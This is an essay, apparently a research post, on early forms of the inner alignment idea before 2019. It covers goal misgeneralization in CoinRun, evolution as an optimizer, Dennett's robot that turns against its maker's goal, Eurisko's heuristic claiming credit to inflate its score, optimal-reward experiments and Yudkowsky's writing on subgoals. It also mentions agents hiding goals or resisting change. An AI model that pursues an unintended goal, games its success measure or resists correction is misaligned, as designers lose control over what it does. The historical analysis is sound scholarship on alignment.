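# Inner alignment before 2019: early versions of the idea and the charge that it was invented to keep AI risk high

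## The charge and the terms needed to test it

Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained AI system to pursue the goal that its training rewarded. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019) named both problems. Arguments about AI risk now depend heavily on the inner one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013) attributes "the lion's share" of the difficulty to pointing a powerful AI at any target at all, and a smaller part to choosing the target. Matthew Barnett quotes the remark in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), an essay on what MIRI's researchers used to find hard.

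Some critics suspect that this emphasis came late and conveniently. They charge that outer alignment, long the centre of the case for AI risk, began to look tractable once AI systems could follow instructions and tell good outcomes from bad ones, and that researchers who wanted to keep the estimated risk high then introduced inner alignment as a new reason for it. Related criticisms, most of them milder, include Tom Adamczewski's essay *A shift in arguments for AI risk* and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, in which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the case for doom has no standard text to answer.

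The charge is that people introduced inner alignment after outer alignment had begun to look tractable, and that they did so to preserve the conclusion that AI risk is high. Dated texts provide a fairly direct test of the timing. The claim about motive depends on the timing, because nobody invents a replacement for an argument before the argument is in trouble. A text that contains the whole idea and was written before then would therefore refute the charge in its plain form. It would not rule out a weaker form, in which people had the idea all along but made it central only when they needed it. Testing that requires comparing how much weight the same authors gave the idea before and after outer alignment began to look tractable.

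Even if the claim about timing is true, the claim about motive needs its own evidence. New technology reveals new problems whether or not anyone wants them, and a worry about what training produces hardly applies to a machine whose goal is written by hand. The date of an argument also doesn't determine whether it is sound.

### An agent that learned to go right

An experiment with a video game illustrates the terms. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not memorise a route, but in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers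 then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

R is the reward for touching the coin, and R′ is an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. The two always agreed on the training levels, so an agent that sought R would have earned the same score as one that sought R′. Other factors therefore determined which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a stand-in goal where it is simpler to learn than the intended one or gives feedback more often, and "go right" looks simpler to learn.

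The base optimizer is the process that searches for a good system. In CoinRun it was the training algorithm, which kept adjusting the agent's neural network to raise the reward. Outer alignment concerns the step from what the designers want to the reward they write down. That step went well in CoinRun, because the designers wanted coins and rewarded the agent for collecting them. The failure was in inner alignment, which concerns the step from the reward to the trained agent's goal.

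In a second version of the case, the designers still want coins but carelessly reward the agent for distance travelled to the right. The agent runs past the coin exactly as before, so an onlooker could not tell the two cases apart. But this agent is faithfully pursuing its training objective, and the designers have an outer alignment problem. Moving the coin around during training would fix only the first agent. So we can't tell whether a story about an AI doing something its makers hate is about inner alignment unless we know what objective they gave it.

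Some readers will object that a training set with the coin always in one place is itself a bad specification, so the CoinRun failure is outer. The objection has some merit, since Langosco and colleagues made the agent pursue the coin far more reliably by placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels, without changing the reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a case that fits the objection less well. Their agent earned a point for each apple, lost a point when a monster hit it, and could pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always present, and tested it on episodes of 200. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ended with fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes. The short episodes did contain the information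 needed to tell the goals apart, since apples earned points and shields never did. More varied training fixed this agent too. The later literature mostly counts the reward, but not the training levels, as the specification, which makes both failures inner.

The remaining term is mesa-optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues coined from a Greek word they translate as "below", as the counterpart of "meta". A mesa-optimizer is a system that was found by a base optimizer and is itself an optimizer. By their definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible plans or outputs and picks those that score well by an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching. The CoinRun agent may not be an optimizer either, since a bundle of reflexes (jump at gaps, avoid enemies,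 keep moving right) would produce the same play.

This matters because in the 2019 paper inner alignment is strictly the problem of the gap between the base optimizer's objective and a mesa-optimizer's. Later writers loosened the link to mesa-optimizers. Shah and colleagues call failures like the coin agent's goal misgeneralization. Their definition requires only that a system's behaviour in the new setting fit some unintended goal while the system keeps the ability to do the intended task. The system need not represent a goal internally. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) equates a badly specified goal with outer alignment failure and treats goal misgeneralization as the other main way that training by reward can go wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization as separate routes to a wrong goal, and uses "inner alignment" only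 for the second.

The wide sense of inner alignment is better for reading older texts. In this sense, inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue the training objective and not some other goal that did well in training. Requiring explicit internal search would exclude writers who saw the problem but lacked a 2019 definition of an optimizer. However, the wide sense also makes precursors easier to find, which biases the test against the charge. An early author who describes a trained system that searches and plans for itself deserves more credit than one who does not.

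### Natural selection as a base optimizer

Long before they could cite a coin-chasing agent, writers on this subject used evolution as their example. Natural selection is an optimizer in a thin sense that requires no mind. Organisms vary, offspring inherit the variations, and variants whose bearers leave more copies become more common. Over many generations this amounts to a search that favours, to a first approximation, inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, counting effects on relatives weighted by relatedness. Selection leads organisms to look "as if" they were designed to maximise that quantity, as Wild and West (2026) put it in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*.

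The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964. He calculated it by taking the number of adult offspring an individual produces and removing the effects of help or harm from its neighbours, so that no offspring counts twice. He then added the effects of the individual's own help and harm on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by a coefficient of relatedness r, which is 1 for a clone, 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling and 1/8 for a cousin.

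From this comes Hamilton's rule, a condition for selection to favour a costly act of help:

rb > c

Here b is the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper, both in offspring. Suppose an animal can give up one offspring so that a full sibling raises three more. Then rb is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds c = 1, so selection favours helping. Counting copies of a rare gene gives the same result. The animal's own offspring would carry the gene with probability 1/2 and each of the sibling's with probability 1/4, so helping loses an expected 1/2 copy and gains 3/4. For a half-sibling, rb drops to 0.75, and selection works against helping.

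Biologists still argue about how widely the concept of inclusive fitness applies. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, concedes to its critics that inclusive fitness makes sense as a property of an individual only if the effects of different actors on reproduction are additive, which he thinks is roughly true under a particular kind of weak selection. Wild and West defend it against a rival measure that also counts the costs and benefits an individual receives from its social partners. The comparison with AI does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it needs only some quantity that selection favours and that people do not consult when they decide how to live.

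Contraception is the standard example of people not pursuing reproductive fitness itself. In the environments in which human drives evolved, sex regularly led to children, so a desire for sex raised fitness whether or not anyone wanted a large family. With reliable contraception, people kept the desire but had far fewer children, and learning what selection favoured in their ancestors does not usually make them stop using it. According to *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes*, researchers measuring fitness in industrialised populations often count sexual partners or ask about age at first intercourse, because numbers of children no longer follow sexual behaviour closely. This mismatch is probably not the whole explanation of small families. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists it, under the name adaptive lag, beside rival hypotheses,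 and *When parental care hurts* (2025) stresses how costly each child has become where schooling pays. But that paper, too, describes very low modern fertility as no longer fitness-maximising.

In the vocabulary of 2019, natural selection is the base optimizer, fitness is its objective, and human beings, who plan and search, are mesa-optimizers with objectives of their own. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and they offer it as an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof". Nobody chose fitness to express what they wanted, so evolution has no counterpart to the designers and, strictly speaking, no outer alignment problem. Writers who apply the comparison to AI have to add the designers, and they can do so in more than one way.

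### Four questions for an early text

An early text can contain a piece of the idea and lack the rest. Four questions separate the pieces:

1. Does the author state that the product of an optimizer can have a different goal from the optimizer?
2. Does the author apply this to AI?
3. Does the author assume that the objective given was the right one, so that the failure is not one of specification?
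4. Did later writers take the idea from this text?

A biologist writing about contraception can recognise that an optimizer's product may not pursue what the optimizer selected for, without thinking about machines at all. Which objective an author had in mind is harder to establish and matters more. Suppose someone writes that humans ignore what evolution favoured, and that an AI might likewise ignore what its makers intended. This may mean that the makers will specify a bad goal and the AI will follow it exactly, or that they will specify a good goal and training will instil a different one. Only the second is an inner alignment problem. Shah and colleagues make this explicit by stipulating that the failure can occur "even when the specification is correct". An older author who did not yet have separate names for the two problems may have meant both, in which case it is fair to say that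 the text contains the idea in part.

An earlier idea can resemble a later one without having influenced it. *Mesa-Optimization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, notes that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised "a similar idea" in December 2003 on SL4, a mailing list where people debated how to build a friendly AI. The page does not claim that anyone got the idea from him. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper, does name an earlier framework it was meant to replace, "optimization daemons". Even a message that everyone forgot is relevant to the claim about timing, because it shows that the idea was available. The claim about motive concerns particular people, so it matters whether they had read the message.

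On all four points, texts written at the time count for more than later recollection. People who learned the 2019 vocabulary will find it hard to remember a 2008 conversation without it, and most of those who remember have taken a side in the dispute. Barnett, for example, distinctly recalls MIRI's researchers emphasizing the value identification problem, the problem of finding a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as humans would. In his summary of their reply, which he admits is a caricature, they always thought the hard part was getting an AI to care about such values. The disagreement can't be settled from memory, so he went back to talks and papers from 2016 and 2017.

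Old texts are also imperfect evidence of when an idea arose. People talk about ideas before they publish them, so a publication date gives only the latest time an idea could have arisen, and a gap in the record is weak evidence that nobody had thought of it. Web pages change after they first appear, and some have no firm date. The *Mesa-Optimization* page, for example, dates the article on optimization daemons to "probably" 2016. A dated message in a mailing-list archive is better evidence than an undated page, and either is better than its author's account fifteen years later.

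## Agents whose goals differ from their maker's, in biology and machine learning, 1964 to 2010

In 1964 Hamilton identified mathematically a quantity that natural selection tends to increase. His result did not require animals to know about that quantity or want more of it, and it left open what animals do know and want. Over the next 46 years biologists, a philosopher and several computer scientists worked on that question or closely related ones. Hardly any of them were thinking about dangerous machines. That makes their work useful for testing the charge, because people who were not arguing about AI risk had no estimate of it to defend.

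### Genes as programmers

George Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, argued in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that his colleagues used the word "adaptation" too freely. A trait can benefit its owner by accident. A flying fish must return to the water or die, but gravity brings it down, so there is no need to suppose that selection gave it an adaptation for descending. Williams called a trait an adaptation for some effect only if selection had shaped the trait because of that effect.

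A biologist who calls a trait an adaptation for something is therefore making a claim about history. The animal need not aim at the effect, or have any aims at all. Williams, who was not writing about machines, separated what selection favoured from what the organism is trying to do. That distinction lays the groundwork for the first of the four questions, whether an optimizer's product can have a different goal from the optimizer, but does not answer it.

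Richard Dawkins went further in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), describing bodies as survival machines, built by genes, that carry those genes into the next generation. Genes act by directing protein production, which is much too slow to steer an animal away from a predator, so they can affect its behaviour only by building a suitable nervous system in advance. Dawkins compared this to writing a chess program. The programmer can't step in during the game, so has to equip the program with strategies for positions that nobody has foreseen.

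One such strategy is to let the animal learn. In Dawkins's sketch, the genes specify which things count as rewarding, such as a sweet taste or an orgasm, and which count as unpleasant, such as pain or an empty stomach. The animal then learns to do whatever brings the rewards. This takes far fewer built-in rules than a full set of instructions, and it copes with a changing environment. But it still depends on a prediction that rewarding things, such as sweet tastes, will keep helping the genes survive. Dawkins noted that the prediction fails for saccharine and masturbation, and that a sweet tooth becomes harmful when sugar is plentiful.

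This is much like the CoinRun experiment, in which an agent learned to run to the right because the coin had always been there. Sweetness went with nourishment in the environment where the taste for it evolved, but later it no longer reliably did. So Dawkins clearly recognised that the product can have a different goal from the process that made it. He used a computer to explain an animal, however, and didn't apply the point to AI. He also thought the difference in goals was rather good news, and ended the book by saying that human beings, alone on earth, can rebel against their genes.

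The third question, whether the objective was the right one, has no clean answer for Dawkins's animal, because either its list of rewards or fitness could count as the objective. If the list is the objective, an animal that drinks saccharine is pursuing it faithfully, and the failure is outer because the list itself is wrong. If fitness is the objective, the list is part of what selection produced, and the failure is inner because that product doesn't match the objective. The same choice comes up wherever one process sets the rewards and another learns from them, as in several of the machine learning experiments below.

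### Why selection does not produce fitness maximizers

In the 1980s, researchers who applied evolutionary theory to human behaviour disagreed about what to measure. Some asked whether people's behaviour in their current circumstances raises their reproductive success, and treated individuals as striving for inclusive fitness. Others thought this was the wrong thing to measure.

Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, was among the second group. Like Williams, he held that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, and he quoted the biologist Ernst Mayr as saying that modern authors all agree on this. Symons argued that any description of an adaptation includes, at least implicitly, a description of the surroundings it fits. A hypothesis about an adaptation is therefore also a hypothesis about features of past environments that lasted long enough for selection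 to act on them. Counting the children of city dwellers is at best an indirect way to test such a hypothesis.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, stated the conclusion more strongly. Present conditions and present selection pressures, they wrote, are irrelevant to the present design of organisms. They returned to the subject in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), a long chapter that contains the sentence for which AI researchers know them. It describes individual organisms as "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". With the reasoning from both works put together and the connecting steps filled in, the argument is:

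1. Selection changes a species by spreading some inherited designs at the expense of others, over many generations.
2. A design spreads because of its average effect on reproduction in the environments where its bearers lived. Selection cannot look at one individual in one situation and tailor its behaviour to what that situation demands.
3. What an individual inherits is therefore a set of mechanisms that respond to cues, such as tastes and feelings, in ways that paid off on average for its ancestors.
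4. If an organism behaves adaptively today, and this isn't luck, the reason is that these old mechanisms are working and that present conditions resemble past ones.
5. Where conditions have changed in a way that matters, the mechanisms go on working as before, and the behaviour need not serve fitness.

In this argument, an organism's goals differ from fitness because selection acts on averages over past environments, while the organism has to act on cues it can detect now. The argument doesn't depend on selection having favoured the wrong quantity, since nobody specified fitness in the first place. An organism also can't use fitness as a signal to learn from, because the effect of a meal or a friendship on its number of descendants shows up only generations later, if at all.

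This makes Tooby and Cosmides the strongest of the biological precursors. They answer the first question with a reason as well as an example, and they place the failure between the objective and the product. Their influence on the later debate is also easy to trace. *Adaptation Executors*, a reference page on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, quotes their sentence. So does an essay on the site Read the Sequences in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, applies it to taste buds and chocolate. Tooby and Cosmides did not apply it to AI in their own works discussed here.

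However, their account doesn't fit the mesa-optimizer of the 2019 paper well, because an adaptation-executer need not search through plans or represent a goal. It runs its mechanisms, and in a new environment it may do something pointless, as a moth does at a lamp. Humans also plan, and their planning is what makes them a worrying comparison for an AI, but the term "adaptation-executer" draws attention away from it. So the argument supports the wide sense of inner alignment better than the strict one.

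### Dennett's robot

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a machine with its own plans in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). (This is the date of a later printing. He circulated a draft in 1986 and published the essay in a book in 1987.) Dennett was arguing about intentionality, the property that thoughts and sentences have of being about something. Several philosophers, including John Searle and Jerry Fodor, held that an artefact derives this property from the people who make and use it, while human minds have it in their own right. Dennett thought that human intentionality is derived too, and he used a thought experiment to argue for this.

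Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than 400 years, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. You could build a fixed installation on a good site, but it couldn't move if someone decided to run a motorway through it. Or you could put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for new sources of energy. Dennett pointed out that this is roughly the choice between being a plant and being an animal.

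You will be unconscious and unable to steer, so you have to design the robot to make its own plans and to put your interests first when it chooses what to do. Other people may have had the same idea, in which case your robot will compete with theirs for fuel and will need to judge when an alliance is worth having. A machine that can do all this will derive subsidiary goals from its main one, and these may occupy it for centuries. Some will be ill-advised "in spite of your best efforts". The robot may even act against your purposes altogether, for example because another robot has persuaded it to give up its mission for some other cause.

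Dennett then applied the story to humans. On Dawkins's account, we are the robots and our genes are the sleepers, so if the robot's purposes are only derived from yours, ours are only derived from those of our genes. Our interests as we see them may well diverge from those of our genes, although we would not exist if we had not served theirs. Dennett acknowledged that the two cases differ, because an engineer foresees and plans, whereas natural selection does not represent or intend anything.

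This essay does better on the first two questions than any of the biology. A maker gives an artificial agent a goal and the ability to plan, and the agent ends up working against that goal. On the third question, the essay is only a partial precursor. The sleeper wants to survive and tells the robot to keep the sleeper alive, so the goal looks correct. But an engineer designs the robot by hand, so no training process comes between the goal and the machine. Dennett's examples of what goes wrong are bad subsidiary plans and persuasion by others. A bad plan for the right goal is a mistake rather than a different goal. Persuasion does change what the robot pursues, but it happens long after the robot is built. Dennett also used the divergence as a premise in an argument about meaning, not as a warning about robots.

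The essay also bears on what it means to say that a trained system has the wrong goal. Dennett imagined a device that accepts US quarters in an American drinks machine. Someone ships it to Panama, where vending machines cannot tell the quarter-balboa from a quarter, and it works exactly as before. One could say that it was always a quarter detector and now makes mistakes, or that it was always a detector of either coin. Dennett argued that nothing inside the device settles which description is right. In his view, only its history and the purposes of the people who chose it can settle this, and when both interpretations are well supported, no further fact decides between them.

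The CoinRun agent raises the same puzzle. While the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, there was perhaps no fact about whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. The practical problem remains even for a sceptic who therefore distrusts all talk of a system's "real" goal. The agent runs past the coin once someone moves it, which is unwelcome whatever one calls its earlier goal.

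Fred Dretske, another of Dennett's opponents, suggested to him that engineers can only assign functions to a robot's internal states, but that a robot that has learned from its surroundings may have states with functions of its own. Fodor had already objected that this requires a sharp line between the learning period and what follows, and asked whether a whistle blows to mark it. Dennett agreed with Fodor. In machine learning the line is often sharp, since engineers stop training and release the system, and much of the later worry concerns what happens after that.

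There is little sign that any of this reached people who worked on AI risk. In a 1994 postscript, Dennett complained that even philosophers had mostly dismissed or ignored his suggestion that people are survival machines for their genes. This puzzled him because, he wrote, the biology behind it was uncontested.

### Eurisko and the rule that took the credit

Computer scientists had meanwhile built a system whose search produced something that exploited the system's measure of success. This was Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976. It was meant to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas, along with new concepts in the fields where it used them. *EURISKO* (Lenat 1983) reported results from eight fields, including set theory, chip design and the design of naval fleets.

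Eurisko stored each concept and each heuristic as a record with named slots. A slot called Worth held a number for the item's value, and another held the name of its creator. The "is a" relation, for example, had a Worth of 600 and listed Lenat as its creator. The journalist George Johnson describes how both slots changed as Eurisko fought simulated battles in the war game Traveller. The concept of an energy gun started with a Worth of 500, out of a maximum of 1000, and fell to 100 after the program found that ships could easily carry enough armour to stop one. At first, all the creator slots held Lenat's name. As Eurisko produced new concepts, more and more of the slots held the names of the heuristics that had produced those concepts.

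As the best-known story about Eurisko is usually told, one of the program's heuristics reached a very high Worth, and Lenat could not at first see what it was contributing. It turned out to be looking for valuable discoveries that other heuristics had made and adding its own name to the list of their creators.

Lenat's design made this possible. Heuristics could create and alter records, including heuristics, which were themselves stored as records. He had also stored the program's control procedure this way so that the program could improve it, but he admitted that its attempts had always caused bugs.

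If the story is accurate, this is mostly an outer alignment failure. Lenat wanted useful heuristics, but the program rewarded heuristics with their names on useful things, and the rule did very well by that measure. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was for the coin, and the agent that ignored the coin lost reward. The rule also had no goal in any demanding sense. It was a short piece of code that would have done the same thing whether or not its Worth rose. So on the third question, Eurisko counts against the view that people had the whole idea early on. It does show that a search process can produce something inside a system that does well while undermining the system's purpose, and that the designer may not notice straight away.

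### Evolving the goal and learning the behaviour

David Ackley and Michael Littman, at the telephone companies' research laboratory Bellcore, built a simulation with the same division of labour as Dawkins's sketch. Kevin Kelly recounts in *Out of Control* that Ackley showed a comic video of it to 250 scientists at the Second Artificial Life Conference in 1990. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes the simulation; some bibliographies date the paper to 1991.

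They wanted to know whether learning could take place with natural selection as the only feedback. A reinforcement learning program normally receives a reward from its programmers, but the simulated creatures in this world did not. The creatures moved around and either survived and reproduced or died.

Each creature inherited genes that set up two neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the creature sensed and produced a number for how good its situation was. This network stayed fixed for life. The action network determined the creature's next move, and the genes set only its starting point. When a move led to a situation with a higher evaluation, a learning algorithm adjusted the action network to make that move more likely. Offspring inherited their parents' genes, with changes, but nothing their parents had learned.

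Evolution therefore determined what a creature treated as good, and the creature learned how to get it. Selection only removed lineages whose evaluation networks led them into trouble, and did not give any creature the goal of surviving. Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together were better than either alone at producing populations that lasted to the end of the simulation. They then ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit to see how stable it was. According to *Out of Control*, successful individuals could live for 25,000 time steps.

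In this design, a creature can inherit a goal that harms it. If its evaluation network gave a high score to the sight of a predator, it would learn to approach predators, and the better it was at learning, the sooner it would do so. Natural selection removes such creatures while there are predators to eat them, but without predators the evaluation can drift freely.

On the first question, the program does have a gap between the optimizer's objective and the creature's goal. The answer to the second is mixed, because the creatures are software but the researchers built them to study learning and evolution. On the third, nobody misdescribed the objective, because creatures simply survived or died in that world and no programmer had to translate survival into a reward. The paper influenced later machine learning, including the work on optimal rewards, but it does not seem to have been a source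 for the debate about AI risk.

### Rewards that are better than the designer's own

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto thought that Ackley and Littman's work came close to their own aims but lacked a theoretical framework. Reinforcement learning theory describes how an agent can learn to collect as much reward as possible, but not where the reward comes from. In animals, it comes from evolution. Singh, Lewis and Barto asked what reward evolution should install if only fitness matters.

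Their answer was a definition, which they gave in words in 2009. The following year Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it as a formula. With slightly simplified symbols, it is:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[ F(h) ], with M drawn from P and h drawn from ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here R is the set of reward functions the agent could have, and P is a probability distribution over environments. To score a candidate r, the agent A is placed in an environment M drawn from P, where it learns from r. This produces a history h, the record of everything the agent observed and did in its lifetime. F gives that history a number, such as the amount of food eaten, and E denotes the average of this number over environments drawn from P. The optimal reward r* is the candidate with the highest average. The agent pursues r and never receives F, which is used only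 to rank the resulting histories.

R includes a fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent for exactly what F counts. The search could always have picked this reward, so r* can never do worse than it. It is less obvious how r* could do better, because the agent would have to get more food by being rewarded for something besides food.

In one experiment, an agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls with gaps. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their locations varied between environments. The agent's fitness rose by one for each time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness directly, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance at every step of becoming thirsty again. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let the agent learn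 for 75,000 steps with each function.

The best reward function distinguished between being thirsty and not being thirsty, even though fitness didn't:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent thus lost an extra 0.04 if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

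The explanation is that the agent had limited time to learn. With endless time, its learning algorithm would find the best behaviour for whatever reward it had. If only food is rewarding, the agent has to discover that a trip to the water, which brings no reward, makes it possible to eat several steps later. A small penalty for thirst makes the value of water apparent straight away. The optimal reward therefore encodes the fact that drinking leads to eating, which each agent would otherwise have to learn for itself.

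In a second experiment, the food was in boxes and had to be eaten at the moment a box was opened. In one version, all the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could do nothing for its fitness during that time. The best reward made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than a hungry agent's other options. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, and was ready when food arrived. Singh and colleagues compare this to play. An observer who saw only the first half would have had no reason to think that the reward had been chosen for getting the agent to eat.

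Singh and his co-authors were thinking mainly of evolution. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) replaced evolution with a human designer. They asked, "Should the artificial agent's goals be the same as the agent designer's goals?" and remarked that people seldom ask this. They answered that the goals should often differ because real agents are limited, and that the right difference depends on those limits.

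They tested this with an agent that hunted for worms in three dead-end corridors. The designer's goal was for the agent to eat as many worms as possible. The agent planned by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and the next worm could be up to eight steps away. If an agent looks only three steps ahead and is rewarded only for eating worms, its planning favors no action when the next worm is further away, so it wanders at random. The researchers added a reward for actions the agent had not taken recently, equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. This reward is 0 for an action last taken one step ago and 0.9 for one last taken ten steps ago. The search set the weight of this reward relative to the reward for eating worms.

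The bonus helped a great deal at intermediate planning depths, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. It made no difference at a depth of zero, because an agent that doesn't plan ignores its rewards. It also made no difference at a depth of eight or more, because the agent could always plan far enough ahead to reach a worm, and the designer's own goal was already the best one to give it.

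In the most striking experiment, they gave the agent unlimited planning but let it see a worm only when it was standing on one. With the designer's goal as its reward, the agent averaged fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, while an agent moving at random averaged about 1,200. With the best internal reward, which gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of worms, it averaged about 14,900. The agent rewarded mainly for novelty therefore achieved the designer's goal far better than the one rewarded only for that goal.

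The artificial agents in this 2010 paper have a goal that differs from the designer's, even though the designer's goal is correctly stated. On the first three questions, this case is closer to the later idea than anything in biology. But Sorg and his co-authors recommended giving agents a different goal. Their reasons are sound but incomplete. The designer chooses r by running the agent and scoring the results with F, so a reward that made the agent neglect the worms would score lower than one that didn't. The reward function is also a short list of numbers, which the designer can read and replace. When they moved the best reward from one of their small worlds to a different one, the agent collected 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 using the best reward found for the new world and 0.034 using the designer's own goal. They called this a small and preliminary illustration that such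 rewards may be robust.

The later worry is about cases where these reasons don't apply. The formula averages only over environments drawn from P, so the definition doesn't limit what an agent with reward r* does in other environments. A thirst penalty that helps where drinking leads to eating would waste effort in a world where thirst is harmless. When a network is trained on a large scale, nobody picks its goal from a list of candidates, so the designer may not know what the agent has come to pursue. These papers don't consider agents that conceal their goals or resist having them changed, and their own agents could do neither. There also seems to be no clear line of influence from these papers to the people who later wrote about inner alignment.

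Sorg and his co-authors also conjectured that the advantage of giving an agent a goal other than the designer's should shrink as the agent's limits loosen, and vanish for an unlimited agent. If so, designers of very capable systems would have no reason to want a gap between the two goals. But the conjecture is about which goal would serve the designer best, and it leaves open whether a search will find that goal. A more capable agent that ended up with a different goal would also be better at pursuing that goal.

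## Friendly AI and the SL4 mailing list, 2001 to 2003

Sorg and his co-authors could read and replace their agents' goals, but a few writers had already begun to worry about machines that might not allow this. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described at nearly book length how to build a machine that would stay benevolent while it improved itself far beyond human ability. He used "Friendly AI" to mean a system that plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them. He published the work through the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

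In his design, programmers deliberately build a goal system and then teach the AI, without a modern training process. The AI wants its supergoals for their own sake and adopts subgoals because it predicts that they will help achieve the supergoals. So when he asked whether an AI's goals could drift from the ones its makers gave it, he was often asking whether the AI could come to pursue a subgoal independently of its supergoals.

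### Can a subgoal take over?

People often asked Yudkowsky about what he called a "subgoal stomp", in which an AI pursues a subgoal in a way that defeats the goal it was meant to serve. In his example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone.

He saw two main ways for this to happen. The AI might not look far enough ahead to notice that people would object. He thought this unlikely in a powerful system, because a mind that can rebuild the solar system can also foresee the objection, and because researchers would first see many harmless mistakes of the same kind in the laboratory. Or the programmers might make the proof a supergoal, perhaps the only one, without giving the AI their reason for wanting it or the fact that they don't want it "badly enough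 to kill six billion people to get it". The first case is a planning failure by an AI with the right goal, while the second is an outer alignment problem, because the AI is pursuing the goal its makers specified.

Later in the work he rejected the idea of a "rogue subgoal" that acts on its own behalf. Subgoals, he wrote, "do not have independent decisive power". One higher-level process chooses every action, based only on how well the action is expected to fulfil the supergoals. Suppose the AI has stored an estimate that some subgoal is 90% likely to lead to its parent goal. Changing the estimate to 100% would give the subgoal more time and resources, but these would be taken from the AI's other goals, so a process that evaluates all the goals would rate the change as undesirable.

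This argument works for the machine he described, but it doesn't apply to a trained neural network, because nobody builds in a central process that checks each action against a list of supergoals.

He also complained that the rogue subgoal theory showed an "astonishingly stubborn persistence" in discussions of AI. So by 2001 other people were suggesting that part of an AI's goal system might break away from the rest, an idea at least related to inner alignment. Yudkowsky rejected it, though he already thought the future of humanity was at stake. His case for the danger did not rest on rogue subgoals, which fits the weaker form of the charge, that people had the idea early but gave it weight only later.

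Yudkowsky did accept that goals could go wrong inside a machine. An AI that had achieved a permanent goal might lock on to a leftover subgoal it had failed to cancel. He also quoted Lenat's 1983 account of Eurisko, which confirms the story about the heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Lenat's remedy was a small body of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Yudkowsky called this kind of failure, in which a self-modifying system damages or exploits its own goals, "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". He expected Lenat's remedy to work only in an AI's early stages. In the long run he wanted the AI to understand what its goal system was for, so that it would reject changes that damaged that system.

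### A machine bred to play chess

Evolution worried Yudkowsky much more. He described natural selection as design and testing with zero intelligence, because it makes random changes and can't look ahead. In his example, someone copies an AI many times, mutates the copies blindly and keeps those that play chess best. Any feature that doesn't help with chess tends to disappear, including Friendliness. With enough computing power, perhaps 10^25 operations per second, this might produce a superintelligence. It probably wouldn't be Friendly, and he admitted he didn't know what it would be.

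Yudkowsky made some predictions about the evolved chess AI's goals. It would evolve an instinct to protect its pawns, which come under threat in games, but not its memory system, which is never threatened. It would not evolve a goal of reproducing. Suppose it starts with that goal, and plays to win because winners get copied. The goal of reproducing adds nothing to its play, so mutation would eventually remove it and leave only the drive to win. Yudkowsky expected any set of supergoals to collapse in this way into the simplest and most efficient one, "Win at chess."

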